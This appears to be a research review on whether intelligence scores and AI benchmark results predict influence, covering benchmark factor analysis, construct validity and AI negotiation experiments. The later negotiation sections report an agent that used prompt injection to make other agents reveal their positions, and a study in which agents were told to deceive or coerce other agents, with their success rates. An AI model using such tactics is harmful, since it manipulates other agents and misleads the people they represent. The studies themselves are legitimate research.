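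The press release quotes Zagorsky as saying that IQ has "really no relationship to your wealth", which goes too far. If intelligence makes people richer by helping them get degrees and good salaries, comparing people in similar circumstances removes much of its effect. The study is better evidence that a high score adds little to wealth among people in similar positions. Wealth also depends on inheritance, marriage, house prices and spending habits, which an aptitude test doesn't measure.

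### Leaders and top earners

Leadership is a more direct form of influence, since leaders get other people to act. Judge, Colbert and Ilies pooled the research on intelligence and leadership in 2004, and Strenze lists their results with those of other meta-analyses. The table compares some of these results with the best estimates for education, occupation and income.

| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | Studies or samples |
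|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 20 |
| Occupational status | 0.45 | 21 |
| Productivity of the group someone leads | 0.33 | 14 |
| Promotions at work | 0.28 | 9 |
| Becoming the leader of a group | 0.25 | 65 |
| Income | 0.23 | 15 |
| Peers' rating of someone's leadership | 0.17 | 64 |
| Popularity in a group | 0.10 | 38 |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 | 5 |

Different teams produced these figures by different methods, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little, but larger ones are informative. Intelligence is more closely related to how much a leader's group produces than to what other people think of the leader. It is only very weakly related to popularity and to success in negotiation, although the negotiation figure comes from only 862 people. Reasoning tests seem to predict outcomes such as a degree better than outcomes that depend on other people's reactions.

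These correlations describe a straight line, but the relation may bend at the top. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) linked the army test scores of 59,000 Swedish men, taken under compulsory conscription, to their later wages. Ability and wages were strongly related overall, but among men earning more than €60,000 a year, average ability stopped rising at about one standard deviation above the mean, a level that about 16% of people exceed. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

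If ability and wages had a correlation of 0.4 and followed a joint normal distribution once wages were rescaled to fit a bell curve, the top 1% of earners would average about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in ability, and the rest of the top tenth about 0.7. Keuschnigg and colleagues found no such gap between the two groups.

Linköping University (2023) reports a similar but weaker plateau in occupational prestige. The differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability. This agrees with Barak and Edelman's point about chief executives. Able people are more likely to enter the professions, but test scores do not predict which of those professionals will hold public office.

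The plateau is limited evidence about whether exceptional ability raises pay, because Keuschnigg and colleagues calculated the average ability of men at each wage, not the average wage of men at each level of ability. Men with exceptional scores are so rare that they could earn far more than others and still hardly change the average ability of top earners. Most of the best-paid men could be fairly able people who were also lucky, well connected or ambitious.

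The plateau is also disputed. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* finds that the relation gets steeper near the top, whether measured as earnings for a given ability or as ability for given earnings. The result holds for both standardised variables and percentiles, so the choice of scale does not seem to produce it. Until someone explains why the two analyses disagree, the plateau is weak support for the claim that extra ability stops raising earnings. The low correlations with income and leadership rest on many more studies and do not depend on the plateau.

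### Which lessons apply to AI models

Intelligence test scores predict education better than they predict income or wealth. Schooling resembles a test, while income also depends on employers and wealth on what people do with their money. AI capability scores will probably predict success at tasks better than profit or power, because profit and power also depend on similar outside causes. The human figures can't be applied to AI models, because they come from studies of people.

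The strong results for job-specific tests also seem likely to apply to AI models. A company choosing a model to handle insurance claims would probably benefit from testing the candidates on a sample of its own claims, as an employer might test an applicant on a sample of the work. A general index can shorten the list first, much as a cheap cognitive test does when there are too many applicants to interview.

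Range restriction affects comparisons of AI models too, but researchers have a better remedy than the formula. They can usually give an older or smaller model the same job as the leading ones, with the same tools and instructions, and observe the whole range directly instead of guessing u. Employers can't do this because they can't find out how the applicants they rejected would have done the job.

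A benchmark run resembles the soldier with the radio more than the cashier in an ordinary week. Developers often choose settings that produce a model's best result, while customers may write vague instructions and leave out files the model needs. Models do not get bored as a cashier might, so the gap between their best and ordinary performance has other causes, but the remedy is still to measure ordinary work over a long period.

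Scores can also bring influence themselves, as in Strenze's third explanation. If companies buy whichever model leads a ranking, that model will reach more people, and its score will appear to have predicted its influence even if the ranking's tests are useless.

Some of the human evidence also reflects limits that all people share. People have similar bodies and lifespans, so even a brilliant person has only so many working hours. Schmidt and Hunter report that a manager or professional at the 84th percentile produces 48% more than an average one, which is a large gain but is limited to one worker's output. An AI model can be copied, so a small advantage in ability could have a far larger total effect.

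Grace points out that AI systems may also lack the legal standing that people have. Intelligence probably correlates with income partly because able people stay in education and move to better jobs. A model does not choose where it is used, so even an excellent one may be used mostly for trivial questions because its customers have nothing harder to ask.

Copying also makes a modest correlation less useful for selection. Suppose test scores have a correlation of 0.31 with performance, for both people and models. If an employer takes the higher scorer from each of 100 random pairs of independent applicants, the chance that they will be a better group than the 100 lower scorers is above 99%, because the individual mistakes average out. A company that runs 100 copies of the higher-scoring of two models has made only one choice. It has about a 60% chance of having picked the better model, and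 a wrong choice affects all 100 copies.

Finally, psychologists can study tens of thousands of people, while there are only a few dozen leading AI models at any time. If a researcher found a correlation of 0.31 across 20 models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.66, so the true correlation could plausibly be zero or stronger than any in the table. The interval also assumes that the 20 models are independent. Models from the same developer often share data and training methods, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

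## How well AI benchmarks predict one another

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the agreement among tests. Similarly, AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If the benchmarks all measure one ability, a regulator could rank models with almost any good benchmark, and researchers could concentrate on whether that ability brings influence. But benchmarks can agree with one another and still poorly predict anything outside a test.

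### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from a table of scores with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. The researcher rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that percentages and ratings become comparable, and calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. The next step is to look for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could have produced these correlations. With a single factor, the equation is

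z_j = λ_j f + e_j

where z_j is a model's rescaled score on benchmark j and f is its position on the factor. The loading, λ_j, is how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor, and e_j is everything peculiar to that benchmark. If the peculiar parts are unrelated to one another and to the factor, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings.

Suppose benchmarks A and B have a correlation of 0.72, A and C of 0.63, and B and C of 0.56. A single factor with loadings of 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C reproduces all three, since each correlation is the product of the two benchmarks' loadings (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for A and B). Squaring A's loading gives 0.81, so the factor accounts for 81% of the variance in A's scores.

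Real scores never fit a single factor perfectly, so researchers can add a second or third to account for the remaining variation. To decide how many to keep, they often use parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the factor of the same rank in nearly all tables of random numbers of the same size.

### The general factor in AI scores

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. One operator runs every test on the leaderboard with the same software. After dropping entries with too few scores, Zhu had 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one reasoning-effort setting, so a model can appear several times.

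Eight of the benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. Zhu calls the other four "economic" because they imitate paid work. GDPval compares models' answers on professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests models on command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test whether a model can use tools to complete a procedure, such as a banking request. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main results use those.

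Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Parallel analysis kept a single factor. The 12 rescaled benchmarks have a total variance of 12, and the first dimension accounted for 9.53 of it, far above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed. The second accounted for 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. When Zhu also extracted three factors to see how the remainder would divide, the first factor carried 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks share.

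Zhu cites earlier research by Ilić and Gignac that found a similar pattern, with an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models. The number of further factors is less certain, because it depends on the rule for when to stop adding them. Using a different rule, Maimon and colleagues found eight factors across 60 models.

A general factor describes only the tests used to derive it. The twelve benchmarks included no test of bargaining or persuasion, and different tests of persuasion may not agree with one another. Zhu also left out the only candidate benchmark that used images, because too few models had scores on it.

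### Release date as a confounder

Newer models tend to score higher on almost everything, so release date can be a confounder, producing a correlation between two benchmarks that have little else in common. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variance in models' positions on the first factor (R² = 0.505).

If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.79 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.7 with release date, their correlation among models of the same age would be (0.79 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²), or about 0.59. One benchmark would then explain 35% of the variance in the other, compared with 62% among models of all ages.

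Zhu did the equivalent for all twelve benchmarks by subtracting each one's trend over time and repeating the factor analysis on what remained. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so 96 configurations are too few to establish how large it was, or even whether there was one. When Zhu counted each model only once, the drop was 24.1 points. A general factor therefore also seems to exist among models of the same age, though it is probably weaker.

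Subtracting the trend over time also removes real progress, because later models have better data and training methods. On an older leaderboard of open models, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that the general factor tracked model size rather than release date. Developers of leading models now rarely publish model sizes, so the analysis uses release date instead.

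The same problem affects claims that scores predict influence, because the number of people using AI has grown as scores have risen. Comparing only models released around the same time avoids this problem, and Zhu recommends it for buyers choosing between current models. Giving an old model and a new one the same job also avoids it, but this doesn't work for outcomes such as sales or adoption, because the models were released into different markets.

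### Why two tests of the economic benchmarks disagree

A separate column for economic benchmarks is useful only if they measure something that a general index misses. Zhu tested this in two ways, with hypotheses and thresholds set in advance, and got opposite results.

In the structural test, the four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own once the trend over time was removed. Parallel analysis again kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks depended mainly on the same one. That factor was not purely economic, because a test of hard coding tasks and a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers also depended mainly on it.

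To test prediction, Zhu hid the scores from one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. Zhu fitted the predictions on four-fifths of the configurations and checked them on the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until every configuration had been used for checking.

| Information used to predict a hidden economic benchmark | Variance explained |
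|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven benchmarks | 81% |

The three factors did only slightly better than the average, but the difference was statistically significant for three of the four economic benchmarks and for all four pooled.

The answers differ because a weak pattern can easily improve predictions without being strong enough to count as a second factor. A second factor has to account for more variance than chance patterns do in a table with only 96 rows, which here meant about one and a half benchmarks' worth. Predictions improve overall if many of them become a little more accurate, and here the typical error fell from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations.

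The gain is not evidence of a distinct economic ability, because using several factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. The whole set therefore seems to contain more than one dimension. The result also depends on the statistical method. Two methods based on decision trees favoured the single average, although they made larger errors overall. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still available to help predict it, so hiding all four at once would have been a harder test.

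None of this is evidence about external economic impact, which Zhu's paper explicitly leaves outside its scope. "Economic" describes the content of the tasks. GDPval ranks models by comparing their answers in pairs, and nobody's income depends on the result. The 81% means that scores on one part of a leaderboard can predict scores on another part that the same operator produced with the same software. To study influence, Zhu would have needed to add a column for an outcome such as profit or, as in the Remote Labor Index, the acceptability of finished freelance work.

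### Labels, formats and willingness

People tend to assume that a benchmark labelled "reasoning" or "bias" measures that concept. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using two ideas from the social sciences. Tests of the same concept should rank models alike (convergent validity), and tests of different concepts should agree less (discriminant validity). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks. They dropped four that barely separated the models and four that gave unreliable results because of formatting.

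Capability benchmarks meant to measure the same skill tended to agree, but the benchmarks mostly failed to distinguish different skills. Tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning often agreed as closely as tests of reasoning agreed among themselves. A strong general factor would produce this pattern. A model's lead on a reasoning benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it is better at reasoning in particular.

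Safety benchmarks with the same label often had correlations with one another that were close to zero or negative. This was true of tests of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content. A word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the tests are badly made.

BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, seems to be mislabeled. Accuracy on it correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" out of prejudice or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish.

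The format of a test also mattered. To predict how closely two benchmarks agreed, Desai and colleagues used whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or written answers graded by another AI model. The coefficient for a shared format (0.28) was twice that for a shared concept (0.14). Some of the general factor could therefore come from features that tests have in common. Most tests are short, with clear instructions and a definite end, unlike a business or a political campaign.

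The one clear pattern among safety benchmarks was that models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. These tests measure a model's willingness to attempt a task, which an average of capability benchmarks mostly leaves out.

### Evidence beyond the benchmark's own questions

Many benchmarks are published without evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues audited 445 benchmarks and found some evidence of it for 53.4%. Only 16% had uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Even benchmarks with evidence of construct validity may never have been compared with a real-world outcome.

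A benchmark can help researchers find better methods even if nobody knows how its scores relate to what people later do with a model. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, whom John Pavlus interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In 2012 a neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures, and set off the deep-learning boom.

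Gevers and Daelemans found that repairing flawed commonsense benchmarks did not make any of them consistently better at predicting performance on eight other language tasks. They tested reworked versions that paraphrased the questions or removed faulty ones, and three of the four ranked the 23 models much as the originals had. Matching benchmarks to tasks by subject, such as social situations, did not help either. Overall, the matched pairs agreed less than the mismatched ones.

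The most practical test was to predict the results of a family of models not used to fit the predictions. On a task about characters with false beliefs, predictions from model size and unrelated tests were worse than guessing the average for every model. Adding the commonsense scores raised the variance explained to 48% on that task, and to 45% on a task about whether a story is physically possible. On tasks about sarcasm and unstated emotions, the predictions remained worse than guessing the average. All eight tasks are small, with between 31 and about 200 questions each, so these figures are rough.

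Mondal and Bhardwaj come closer to real use by describing 28 cases of deployed systems that tested well and then disappointed. Some show that a score can accurately predict the wrong thing. One health-care algorithm predicted patients' future costs, but its users treated the result as a measure of medical need. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those the system enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

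However, the list contains only failures. Suppose that 20% of high-scoring systems fail in use, compared with 60% of low-scoring ones. Scores would be very informative, but a determined researcher could still find 28 high-scoring failures. To judge the scores, one would also need to know how many high-scoring systems succeeded, and how many low-scoring systems succeeded or failed. The cases also vary in quality. One, about AI-written study summaries, relies on human memory experiments from 2006 and 2011 and an inference that the summaries would do harm.

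In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of tests before release to reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They write that such tests often seem to overstate practical usefulness because they don't capture the full complexity of real tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly reports consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and the real tasks they do reliably.

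Scores can overstate how useful models are and still predict which models are more useful. If every model were exactly half as useful as its score suggested, the scores would still rank the models perfectly. If some models were as useful as their scores suggested and others were useless, the ranking would be unreliable too. Uniform overstatement undermines claims about amounts of influence, while uneven overstatement also undermines comparisons between models. We can't tell which problem we have from a list of disappointments.

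### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A benchmark usually reports how often a model gets a question right on one try, but someone who leaves a model to work unattended needs to know how often it will get everything right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured both with 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

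Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times. A stricter measure, calculated from these results, is the chance that a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in all. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Every model was nearly certain to get at least one of the 16 answers right.

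| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all 16 tries must be right. Scores on this stricter measure would have been far lower if errors had occurred at random. With an independent 97.8% chance of being right on each try, GPT-6.2 Astra would have got all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It did better because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts. Refusals also lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score, which would have been 67.4% on the stricter measure if they had counted as correct.

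Requiring models to succeed on all 16 tries, rather than on a single try, changes the gaps between their scores much more than their order. Only two pairs of adjacent models swap places in the ranking of 18. A buyer could therefore use the single-try score to pick the more reliable model, but not to judge whether it is reliable enough for the job.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so error rates on everyday easy questions are probably lower. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, a problem that matters little for work done entirely in text. People got 90.8% of the original prompts right, even after Kelly and colleagues had removed any that fewer than three of four people could solve, and they were not asked to answer each prompt repeatedly.

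The distinction is similar to that between maximum and typical performance in human workers, and it could help explain why a capable model has little influence. In a long task, one early mistake can ruin all the later steps. An agent that checks its own work may recover, but *Humanity's First Exam* does not measure how often this happens because it uses single questions without tools.

### From agreement to influence

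The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a score supports a conclusion beyond the test only with further assumptions, which someone has to defend. To predict a model's results on new questions of the same kind, it is normally enough to assume that the test questions are independent of the model, are a random sample of the questions of interest, and are numerous enough. A conclusion about influence requires much more. For example, it requires assuming that customers notice the quality the test measures and can act on it, and a test's agreement with eleven others does not support that assumption.

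Even if one test predicts profit, another test that correlates strongly with it may not. Suppose test A has a correlation of 0.88 with test B, which is roughly what 77% of variance explained implies, and B has a correlation of 0.3 with profit. The correlation between A and profit could still be anything from −0.19 to 0.72, because nearly a quarter of the variance in A is unrelated to B and could be related to profit in either direction. If nobody has measured how B relates to profit, we can't tell from the correlation between A and B whether either test predicts profit.

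The general factor does make existing evidence about influence easier to use. If the part of A that B doesn't share is unrelated to profit, A's correlation with profit will be about 0.26, close to B's. So if one general index predicts an outcome in an experiment, untested general indexes probably will too. If an index fails, replacing it with another general index is unlikely to help much. Measuring something that both leave out, such as willingness or consistency, is more likely to help.

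## A marketplace where stronger and weaker models bargained

Strenze found that intelligence was almost unrelated to people's success in negotiation. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment on whether the same is true of AI models. The company, which makes the Claude models, set up a market in which a stronger and a weaker model traded on behalf of its employees. Both models had the same money, tools and permissions, so neither started with an advantage in resources.

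### Four copies of one market

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office who had belongings to sell. Each had a $100 budget, which they received afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had earned and spent. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how the AI agent trading for them should behave. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and agreed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Nobody could step in once trading had begun.

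Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, so people brought in the goods and exchanged them. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants didn't learn which market was real or how the markets differed until after they answered a survey.

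Anthropic assigned the models at random, so Opus users did not start with better goods or more money on average. Some people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could also compare the same person's results with each model.

### What the stronger model gained

People completed about two more deals (2.07) with Opus than with Haiku. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good, was 0.001. An item was also 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell if Opus offered it, but the evidence for this effect is weak because its p-value, 0.057, is just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

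Anthropic compared prices using the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12, but the estimates are rough. The p-values imply 95% intervals of about $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers. For example, Opus asked for $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65. Haiku asked for $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35.

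Someone who made five sales and five purchases would be $25.65 better off with Opus (5 × $2.68 + 5 × $2.45), about a quarter of the budget. But the average participant in the real market made between five and six deals, which would make the gain about $14.

Items cost $24.18 on average when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, a difference of $5.55. The two cases differ in the buyer's model, but the averages also cover different goods. The comparison of identical items puts the effect of the buyer's model at $2.45, and the rest of the gap may reflect which items sold.

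Some participants had asked their agents to bargain aggressively. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the effect was not significant. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others.

Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Aggressive instructions raised the estimated chance of a sale by 5.2 percentage points, close to the 6.6 points for Opus. The 95% interval for their effect on what buyers paid runs from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as Opus did. Anthropic did not assign instructions at random, and measuring their effect meant comparing different people, which gives much noisier results than comparing people with themselves.

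### An advantage over whom?

A relative advantage depends on other people having something worse, while an absolute advantage remains when everyone has the same thing. Gains from haggling are relative, because every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. If the two effects on price simply add up, as Anthropic's statistical model assumes, the same item would sell at these prices:

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Price compared with two Haiku agents |
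|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | no difference |
| Opus | Haiku | $2.68 higher |
| Haiku | Opus | $2.45 lower |
| Opus | Opus | $0.23 higher |

A seller who switches from Haiku to Opus gains $2.68, but only $0.23 if the buyer switches too. A person with five sales and five purchases gains $25.65 by switching alone. If everyone switches, that person gains nothing, because they earn $0.23 more on each sale and pay $0.23 more on each purchase. Each person still does better with Opus whatever the others choose. If the stronger model costs more, everyone could therefore end up paying for it while trading at almost the same prices as before. This is similar to Grace's example of brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers.

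The two extra deals might be an absolute advantage, since a voluntary trade should leave both sides better off. But Opus agents may have made deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged about 199. These totals don't suggest that more Opus agents led to more trade, although one of those three was also all Opus.

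In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated haggling over real products such as cars, electronics and homes to measure how much money a weaker agent loses. Their baseline was a negotiation between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time. Compared with that baseline, weaker models paid about 2% more as buyers and received about 9.5% less as sellers. The set-up may explain part of this imbalance. The two strong agents settled about 6% below the retail price, so a weak buyer who paid full price would not have lost much, while a weak seller could lose far more. In Project Deal, where no retail price set a ceiling, buyers and sellers lost almost equal amounts.

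### What the participants noticed

People with the weaker model generally did not notice that their deals were worse. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average fairness rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Someone who pays $14 for a lamp cannot know that another agent would have got it for $12.

The survey also asked participants to rank what they had bought and sold in each of the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if people had no preference. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. People may also have cared more about getting things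 they wanted than about saving a few dollars.

The model seemed to affect prices but make little difference to satisfaction, so a researcher's conclusion would have depended on which of the two they measured.

### How far the result reaches

Project Deal compared only two models, both from one company. It is good evidence that a company's best model can out-bargain its smallest model from the same generation, but two models are too few to show how closely bargaining success follows a capability score or what a five-point lead on an index would be worth.

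All the evidence comparing Opus with Haiku comes from the two mixed markets, where the goods were real but nobody carried out the deals. This probably did not change how people instructed their agents, because they didn't know which market's deals would be honored. The price estimates also cover only items that sold. Anthropic warns that they may overstate the model's effect on price if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

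The participants were volunteers trading cheap items with colleagues, and one told Claude that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". The gap could be wider when companies bargain as hard as they can. It could also be narrower, because a company with a lot of money at stake would probably check each deal before signing.

### Bargaining between models from different companies

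In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The quantity determined their combined profit and the payment determined how they split it, so the study could examine value creation and division separately.

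Stronger models created more value. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the companies' flagship models achieved 98.9% of the possible joint profit, compared with 91.0% for their weakest models. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the flagships never did. This is an absolute advantage, because when two businesses both use strong models, each is less likely to sign a bad contract. But once Liang and Xu set aside the loss-making contracts, a model's tier (flagship, middle or weakest) accounted for only about 5% of the variation in joint profit.

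Capability was a less reliable guide to who got the larger share. Among OpenAI's models, the results resembled those of Project Deal. GPT-5-mini got 35.2% of the profit when it bought from the stronger GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 got 52.3% when the two swapped roles. The pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max created nearly as much joint profit as the other two flagships when it negotiated with itself. But when it sold to them, it kept only 27.3% of the profit, compared with 43.3% for GPT-5.2 and 47.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in the same role. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) similarly reports that larger models bargained better within Google's Gemini series, but not consistently across all the models tested.

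One instruction affected the split of profit more than the choice of model did. Liang and Xu told each agent how much value a deal would lose with every extra round, which was 10% for a patient agent and 60% for the most impatient. In matches between the two OpenAI models, the buyer got about 67% of the profit when only the buyer was patient, and about 26% when only the seller was. That difference of about 40 points is more than twice the 17 points from swapping the models. Aggressive instructions may have had less effect in Project Deal because they mostly changed how an agent talked, while the patience setting changed what it stood to gain by waiting.

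### Warmth, strategy and practice

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested instructions on a much larger scale in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). People from dozens of countries entered a competition to write instructions for AI agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. All the agents used the same underlying model, so they would have had the same capability score, and that score could not have predicted which of them would win.

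An AI model rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents, which tended to express gratitude and use positive language, reached more deals. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but the two sides created less value together. The agent best at claiming value used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages to make other agents reveal their positions. Its counterparts were among the least satisfied in the competition. The best all-round agent had instructions to work through its goals, its limits and the other side's priorities before making an offer. It reached agreement 81% of the time and ranked near the top for both creating and claiming value.

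Nobody assigned warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, says that warmth may also matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating.

A test of strategy may predict bargaining better than a general leaderboard. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had twelve models play more than 40,000 matches of newly generated card games with betting. They then tried ten models on six different games, including a market and a contract negotiation. The models' rankings in the two sets of games had a correlation of 0.95. The correlation was still 0.90 after they controlled for scores on LMArena, a general leaderboard, although with only ten models the 95% interval runs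 from 0.34 to 1.00. LMArena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so an index of difficult tasks might have predicted the results better. The result fits the evidence on human workers, whose performance is easier to predict from tests designed for the job.

Training for negotiation can also outweigh general ability. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model practised bargaining as a buyer, then scored 0.77 on new cases. That was nearly double the score of GPT-5.4, the best model without this training. Kimi-K2-Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, scored 0.34. The trained model had an advantage because the new cases came from the same collection as its practice cases, but any general index would almost certainly have ranked it well below GPT-5.4.

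### Persuasion, deception and coercion between agents

Agents can also get their way by lying or making threats. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, studied this in several settings, one of which involved two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their users. An assistant scored 1 for its user's preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable time, and 0 for a bad time or no meeting. With instructions to negotiate fairly, it got the preferred time in only 2.7% of runs. Other instructions gave very different results:

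| Instruction | Got the preferred time | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Deception raised the average score by 0.29. Persuasion left it almost unchanged because failed negotiations cancelled out the gains. Failed negotiations also cancelled out the gains from threats, although those runs allowed fewer turns, which may have made failure more common. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker link between lying and success when 13 models negotiated business-school cases. Each one-standard-deviation increase in how much more an agent lied than its opponent was associated with the agent getting about 2 percentage points more of the value.

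Whether persuasion worked often depended on the other agent. In that role, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to offer a compromise, which the persuading agent turned down. Persuasion lowered the score in five of six pairings with Sonnet 4.6, but raised it in seven of twelve pairings with the other two models. A single persuasion score for each model would hide this difference.

Smith and colleagues found no clear ranking of models by persuasiveness because results varied so much between settings. When agents tried to steer a fellow research agent towards a less useful project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often succeeded and GPT-5.4 had little effect. Yet GPT-5.4 was better at the card games in *GENSTRAT*, so strategic skill does not seem to guarantee persuasiveness, even when the target is another AI model.

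The results also depended on whether the models were willing to use coercion. In the tests where one agent had to get another to approve a flawed request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce 95% of the time. Across all the models, an instruction to coerce raised the approval rate by 5.7 percentage points. In the runs where an agent tried coercion, the increase was 15.0 points, though Smith and colleagues think this figure is probably too high. The lower figure is the better guide to what these models will do if a user simply asks, while the higher one is more relevant to a user who finds a way around the refusals.

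## AI systems running shops and doing paid work

Project Deal tested haggling over single items. A business also has to find suppliers, keep goods in stock and avoid running out of cash, and often has to do so for months. Researchers have tested whether AI agents can do this in simulations and in real shops. Other studies have given agents freelance projects to complete or money to trade with.

### A simulated vending machine

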